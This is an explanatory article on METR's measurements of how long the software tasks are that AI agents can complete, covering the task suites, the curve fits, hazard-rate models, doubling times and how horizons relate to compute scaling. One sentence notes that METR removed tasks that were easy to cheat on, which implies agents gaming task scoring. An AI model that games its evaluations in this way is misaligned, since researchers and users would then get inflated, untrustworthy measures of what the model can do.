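# METR's AI task time horizons and the view that returns to compute are logarithmic

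## What does METR's time horizon measure, and how fast has it grown?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. In March 2025 it published a chart showing that the length of the software tasks AI agents can finish about half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, and a task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Another view of the same years is that progress has been steady but has required ever more computing power, or compute. Developers have kept multiplying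 the compute they use, and on this view each multiplication has produced a gain of about the same size. Many people cite the exponential growth in METR's chart as evidence against this view.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Returns are logarithmic when each equal gain requires multiplying the input by the same factor. Suppose a test score rises ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. Raising the score from 40 to 50 then takes ten times as much compute, and raising it from 40 to 60 takes a hundred times as much. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the score rises linearly, by ten points every two years.

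Whether that straight line contradicts METR's curve depends partly on what the vertical axis measures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about exponential progress or stalling need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that AI capability has no such scale. METR borrowed a unit from outside AI, the time people take to complete tasks.

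### From task attempts to a horizon

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025.

METR began with 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97, which take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The team wrote the remaining 66, called software atomic actions, which take between one and 30 seconds. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task involves finding a bug in the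 input files of a molecular dynamics simulation, and an eight-hour task requires rewriting a financial backtesting program to run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip. The very short tasks are needed to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task that takes a person more than a minute.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. It recorded their screens and offered bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. The professionals made 558 attempts, and 286 succeeded. METR's own staff timed the short actions. For an HCAST task, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that nobody had completed under the proper conditions. Every RE-Bench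 task counts as eight hours.

The agents then attempted each task about eight times, with access to Python and a command line. A program scored every attempt, and the team converted each score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, the passing threshold is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An attempt that makes partial progress but falls below the threshold counts as a fail, which lowers the results on the hardest tasks.

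Success falls as human time rises. Averaged over all the models, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to this decline. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is one half, whatever the value of b. Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

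t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

A model with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 50% on one-hour tasks. A four-hour task is four times the horizon, and 4^0.6 is about 2.3, so the predicted success rate is 1/3.3, or roughly 30%. For the 80% time horizon, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the horizon is about 6 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. The 95% horizon is less than half a minute.

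The gap depends on b. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of a little under 0.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

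### What the number leaves out

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says people have often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complicated. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. The most common mistake is to think it means the agent works on its own for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise.

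An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even if the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such an agent a particular two-hour job may therefore face near-certain success or near-certain failure, and can't tell which from the horizon alone.

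The steps of a long task, in METR's sense, also have to depend on each other. An example would be something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

It is even harder to infer from these tasks how well AI would do whole jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The human times used to measure task length are also those of people new to the work. On a handful of real fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues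 found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a capable freelancer on their first day, and an experienced employee might need far less than eight hours for the same work.

Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task had about three, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8% beyond what the task's length predicted. But performance on the messier tasks did not improve noticeably more slowly over time, so messiness appears to affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. None of the tasks had more than eight features, so the comparison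 doesn't show what happens beyond that.

### The trend from 2019 to early 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that pace the horizon grows a little more than threefold a year. The horizon at an 80% success rate doubled every 213 days, so the choice of success rate changes the horizon's length but barely affects its growth rate.

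The interval comes from resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the individual runs 10,000 times, and recomputing the trend each time. The horizons themselves are much less certain than the slope of the trend. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will stay about the same. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction. It accounted for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons were less certain.

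An exponential curve fits METR's data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A linear trend would add the same number of minutes each year, while a hyperbolic one would speed up until it reached infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve over time, which would flatten out toward a ceiling, because the data show no slowing. This is a reason not to include a ceiling yet, but only weak evidence that none exists. As METR points out, the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A doubling may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

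Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that growth was speeding up. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but this figure rested on few models over a short period, and the team declined to extrapolate from it. When they used only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onward, the doubling time was 191 days, close to the long-run figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of repairs to public software projects, horizons doubled in around 70 days, although the team thought that low time estimates for the easiest repairs had exaggerated the speed.

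Some of the improvement came from agents getting better at noticing their own mistakes. METR labeled 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failed runs, while o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

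### A larger suite and a shorter doubling time

By the end of 2025 the original suite, now known as TH1, was nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31. METR also removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and re-tested 14 models. The table shows the time horizons of seven of them in minutes, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

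| Model | 50% time horizon on TH1 | 50% time horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

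Older models moved down and newer ones moved up, which makes the line between them steeper. The doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days, as it was on TH1 with its later models included (interval 162 to 223). That agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, however, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 (129 to 211) to 131 days on TH1.1 (107 to 161). For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, though METR published no intervals for these estimates.

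Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year, every 131 days by about seven, and every 89 days by about 17. METR attributes the change between suites to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The two fits for the period since 2023 use mostly the same models, so the new tasks probably explain most of the one-fifth drop in doubling time. But both suites show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period, so the acceleration does not depend on the new tasks.

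### The measurements of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used the trend to predict the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

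Cotra revised her forecast after seven weeks. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. That was half her median forecast, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The pace of progress changed her mind, with ten months of the year left, as did examples of agents building a web browser or a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With so few tasks unsolved, the data only weakly constrain the fitted curve for the longest tasks.

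METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On May 8 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. It would have been hard to tell a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60 hours.

In November METR moved to a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks, and published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He gives no confidence interval for either figure.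 He notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates, and that models still fell short of people on tasks requiring judgment.

A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth a year. This falls between TH1.1's doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it confirms the faster recent pace but doesn't show further acceleration. Press accounts of the update, including Newsroom America's, say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That figure matches later fits to recent models, but the trend line that made the chart famous in March 2025 had a doubling time of seven months.

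Someone extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, with a doubling every seven months, would have predicted about eight hours by November 2026. A work week is around 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach one working month, which they set at 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 40 hours takes two more doublings, which at the current rate would happen by the middle of 2027.

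Forty hours is well above Cotra's January median and right at her 80th percentile, but less than half of what she guessed in March. The comparison is rough because she was forecasting results on the old suite, and TH2 contains different tasks. Still, the long-run trend underestimated growth in 2026. Cotra raised her forecast in March because of one noisy measurement and some impressive demonstrations, and she seems to have raised it too far for the models that METR has measured.

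## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate as tasks get longer?

METR's logistic curve describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. It is odd that an agent could manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, which can look like two eight-hour tasks in a row. In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He argued that one number per agent, its hazard rate, accounts for METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet. As in METR's measure, minutes refer to the time a human would take.

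### The half-life model

If the hazard rate is the same throughout a task, success declines in the way a radioactive sample decays:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T is both the 50% time horizon and the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a T of 60 minutes has a hazard of about 1.2% per minute, and it completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

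Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of steps, and one failed step ends the attempt. Suppose each step fails with probability e, independently of the others. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, and setting this to one half gives

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps, even though success on a single step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. The steps don't have to be equal in length. The model only requires that an hour of work carries the same risk whether one counts it as a single task or as six ten-minute tasks.

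The same formula gives a horizon of T × log₂(1/p) at any success rate p. The 80% horizon is about a third of T, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. For the agent with a one-hour half-life, these are 19 minutes, 9 minutes, 52 seconds and 5 seconds. Ord also calculated that, if horizons keep doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it.

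Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They matched the data better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others. Judging by eye, he found the overall fit about equal, and he called for a formal comparison. He preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, while the exponential predicts 19 minutes from its 50% horizon, a difference well within the noise.

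METR's human testers did not fit the constant-hazard model. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% did at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time task length doubles, but under the model the rate should be squared.) This may be because people are better than agents at fixing their earlier mistakes. But the human data also combine people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern even if each person has a constant hazard.

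### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of how long patients or machine parts survive, adds one shape parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rises with time when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. With a falling hazard, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. If k is 0.6 and T is 60 minutes, the hazard is about 3.6% per minute after one minute, 0.7% after an hour and 0.4% after four hours.

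Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned that these are estimates of two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for early models that failed almost every task.

Ord accepted the result in February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He put the typical value of k for agents at about 0.6. The table shows the success rates that different values of k imply when the 50% horizon is one hour.

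| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The revision raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The agent's predicted chance of completing a four-hour task is about 20%, more than three times the chance under a constant hazard. METR's logistic curve, with the b of 0.6 from the earlier example, gives about 30%. On a one-minute task, the predicted failure rate is 6%, about five times the rate under a constant hazard.

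The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. The Weibull fit better for seven of 14 AI models and the logistic for the other seven, while a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. In a METR (2026) research note, the statistician Alexander Barry compared the curves' predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the two again did about equally well. These results do not undermine Ord's revision, because METR's curve also has a declining hazard whenever b is 1 or less, as it is for most of the models tested.

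### Recovery from errors or a mix of tasks

Hamilton read the decline as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. An agent that has got through the first part of a task has probably understood it, and may have fixed its early mistakes. If so, Ord's chain-of-steps model is wrong in an important way, because a failed step does not always end the attempt.

But METR's curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, rather than tracking an agent's progress through a single task, and some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on the harder half of tasks and five hours on the easier half. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 12.5% of the hard ones and 87% of the easy ones, for an average of about 50%. On four-hour tasks, it succeeds at almost none of the hard ones and 57% of the easy ones, for an average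 of 29%. A single half-life of one hour would have given 6%. The hazard seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within every task, because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any of METR's curves with b of 1 or less, could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curves could even come from tasks whose hazards rise as the work goes on. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53, close to the value that persuaded Ord. Even a perfectly measured success curve is therefore not enough to show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

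Repeated attempts at the same task show that tasks of equal length differ a great deal in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. GPT-5's results on most tasks near its horizon were also all-or-nothing.

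Zhao also used the repeated runs to test whether hazards decline within tasks. If the hazard is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed at it twice in a row as to succeed once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. Averaged over many tasks, the chance of two successes at one length should therefore equal the chance of one success at double that length. If hazards decline within tasks, the length at which one success is as likely as two at the original length should be more than double, and if they rise, it should be less than double.

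The matching length was not reliably more than double for any model in any of Zhao's main analyses. For the five strongest models tested on METR's original suite it was reliably less than double, and for GPT-5 it was only about 1.2 times. The result was similar for nine of the ten strongest models on the enlarged suite, but it disappeared for all ten when Zhao kept only tasks on which people had been timed. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from these data. So the evidence for a rising hazard is weak. Even if the rise is real, it could mean either that errors compound or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does.

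The mix of tasks is the better-supported explanation for the decline in failure rate. Repeated runs show the variation between tasks that this explanation requires, and no sign that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. To settle the question, researchers would need experiments that vary the length of a single task, like those on long step-by-step execution.

The two explanations have different consequences for someone using an agent. If failures happen at random along a chain of steps, a second attempt at a failed task has a fair chance of succeeding. If failures are concentrated in tasks the agent can almost never do, a second attempt will probably fail too. But a user who learns to recognize those tasks can avoid them, and the agent will be much more reliable on the rest than its average suggests.

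### Reliability above 50%

Thomas Kwa, the original time-horizon paper's lead author, points out in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations that some work is worth handing to an agent only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Examples would be tasks where errors do serious damage or are hard to detect. At such high success rates, the choice of curve matters far more than it does near 50%. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. Under the Weibull curve, the 50% horizon would have to double about ten times before the 99% horizon reached one hour, compared with about six times under a constant hazard. Ten doublings would take about six years at one every seven months.

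Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth of the one METR's curve implies. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Measuring them would be expensive. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

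Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. This happens because a logistic curve has to be shallow to fit failures on very short tasks, and a shallow curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Some of the apparent decline in hazard may therefore come from occasional failures on trivial tasks, which have little to do with how agents handle long ones.

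Estimates from models that account for differences in difficulty disagree even more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random, because the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Barry built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspects that Moss's horizons are so short because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Someone who needs 80% reliability on a particular kind of work would do better to test the agent on that work than to rely on any of these numbers.

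### From one agent to the next

Ord's original model and the revision both describe how a single agent's success varies with task length, but neither determines how fast T grows from one AI model to the next. Ord observes that if a new AI model has half the hazard of its predecessor at every point in a task, all its horizons are twice as long, whatever the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, as one would expect if hazards were halving about every seven months while the shape stayed the same. Because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, their agreement is weaker evidence for this than two independent measurements would be. Hamilton's finding that k did not change systematically as AI models improved also suggests that the shape stayed the same. But the half-life model would fit just as well if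 each halving of the hazard took seven years, or ten times as much compute as the last.

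## Can returns to compute be logarithmic while time horizons grow exponentially?

How fast an agent's hazard falls from one model to the next depends on the resources developers put in and how much improvement they get in return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He meant mainly data, training compute and inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while it works on a request.

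Altman did not think this made spending unwise, because he holds that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence is the logarithm of resources and value is an exponential function of intelligence, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and value grows as a power of resources. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, each additional dollar eventually adds more value than the one before. The case for exponentially growing investment depends on this claim about value, but the post offers no measurements of value to support it.

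Ord had drawn a gloomier conclusion a month earlier in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. He began with an OpenAI chart on which its o1 model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for high school students rises in a straight line, but only because the compute axis is logarithmic. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In OpenAI's 2020 measurements of language models, halving the test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, took about a million times as much compute. That relationship is strictly a power law with an exponent of 0.05, not a logarithm. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but Ord thinks this lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

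Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) applies the same criticism to inference. Running a model many times on a problem and keeping the best answer is brute force, and it also gives a nearly straight line on such charts between about 20% and 80% success. The most expensive version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI test, where an untrained person would solve each puzzle for $3. Ord expected falling costs to close a gap of that size in about five years. If costs fell tenfold each year, the rate in Altman's post, it would take three.

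Ord called AI progress impressive as a function of time but poor as a function of resources, and he acknowledged that real-world effects might scale much better than test scores do.

### Score, horizon, compute and time

In the earlier example, compute grows tenfold every two years and each tenfold increase adds ten points to a test score. Suppose each tenfold increase also triples the 50% time horizon.

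| Year | Compute | Test score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 1,000 | 70 | 27 hours |

The score grows logarithmically with compute. The horizon follows a power law with diminishing returns, so a thousand times the compute yields only 27 times the horizon. The horizon grows exponentially over time only because compute also grows exponentially.

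METR's chart plots horizon against time, while Altman and Ord describe how scores and losses change with compute, so the chart can't refute their claims. Altman's rule even holds in this example if one counts progress in doublings of the horizon, because each doubling takes the same multiple of compute.

### How small gains per step compound

The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* attributes the much faster growth of horizons than of scores to the length of the tasks. The benchmarks that show logarithmic returns mostly test one step at a time, whereas much of the economic value lies in long tasks, where many steps all have to go right. A commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected the post by noting that steady gains in accuracy per step make the longest feasible task grow faster than linearly, but not necessarily exponentially.

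An exponential needs a more specific assumption. As in Ord's chain of steps, the length of task an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step. Let that error fall as a power of compute, e = kC^(−α), and let compute double every D months. After t months the horizon is

n ≈ (0.69/k) C₀^α × 2^(αt/D)

where C₀ is the compute at the start. The horizon therefore doubles every D/α months. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the error, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the gains in accuracy shrink from 5 points to 2.5 and then 1.25. The horizon still doubles each time, from about 7 steps to 14, 27 and 55.

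How fast the horizon grows depends entirely on α. Ord's essay puts the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, at about 12-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.3 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months then requires an α of nearly 0.5. If errors per step fell only as fast as test loss did in OpenAI's 2020 measurements, with an exponent of 0.05, the horizon would double about every five and a half years. Compounding can turn diminishing returns into exponential growth, but the growth METR measured also requires errors on agents' tasks to fall far faster than test loss does.

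*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes the compounding argument in detail and tests part of it. It shows that time horizons can grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy per step keep shrinking. The calculation assumes exponential growth and derives the accuracy required, so it does not show that errors on real tasks fall in this way.

Their experiment tested only execution by removing the need for planning and knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model,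 Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, but the team did not fit a scaling law because it had at most four sizes per family.

The error rate was not constant, either. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect when the history had no mistakes but still did worse when it had some. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong.

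This experiment varies the length of a single kind of task, which is not possible with METR's data, and its results do not support the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. When models worked without reasoning, failure became more likely with each mistake. But the task gives no credit for correcting an error, so the experiment could not have detected the recovery that Hamilton had in mind.

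Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could complete in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without reasoning first, managed at most six. The compounding argument predicts differences this large between models that all find a single step easy. However, adding up numbers is much simpler than software engineering, and success at it is at most a necessary condition for success on long real tasks.

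### Does the exponential come from the scale?

The same results can show exponential growth when measured as a time horizon and linear growth when measured as a benchmark score. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 15 doublings of length, from 2 seconds to about 18 hours, each doubling of a model's horizon brings roughly another fifteenth of the tasks within reach and adds about 7 percentage points to its score. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the score rises by about 11 points a year. Over three and a half years, the horizon grows from one minute to about an hour, while the score rises from about 33% to 72%.

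METR's real suite behaves much like this. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more points of raw score, and that the score has risen roughly linearly over time, with a steeper slope since 2024. He thinks more data would not settle which chart is right, because capability has no natural scale. A time horizon is measured in minutes and has a true zero, but doubling it doesn't necessarily double capability, just as halving a person's reaction time doesn't make them twice as intelligent.

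Lewis suspects that the time humans need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in minutes. The logarithm of the horizon would then be closer to what people mean by capability than the horizon itself, though he does not claim that it is the correct scale. He points out that if the horizon measured capability directly, METR's figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6 would mean that the step between these two versions, released less than three months apart, was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

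Staff at METR have answered parts of this argument. One pointed out that other curves fitted to the same results also produce the exponential, so it does not come from the logistic curve. It arises because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen roughly linearly. Another researcher replied that METR had chosen the tasks to cover a wide range, and that covering many orders of magnitude matters more than spreading the tasks exactly evenly. He also found the exponential link between difficulty and time natural, because a task one level up usually consists of several tasks from the level below. For example, a shopping trip consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving home.

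The mix of tasks affects how the score grows much more than how the horizon grows. On a suite with tasks spaced evenly in minutes from zero to 18 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would score roughly 5%, a two-hour model 11% and a four-hour model 22%, so the score itself would curve upward. The growth in minutes is a finding about the models, as long as the human times are right. But Lewis is right that a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

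The METR researcher did not expect an agent with twice the time horizon to feel twice as useful. Its user has to step in half as often, but each time there is about twice as much code to understand, and the agent's failures are more complicated. He would not be surprised if a doubling made work only about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer than the agent's horizon. If horizons double every seven months, such work would get about 37% faster each year. The speedup would still grow exponentially, but it would take more than two years to double.

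### If compute slows

If exponential growth in compute produces the exponential in METR's chart, slower growth in compute should flatten it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. After a short adjustment period, this gives

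growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the horizon's.

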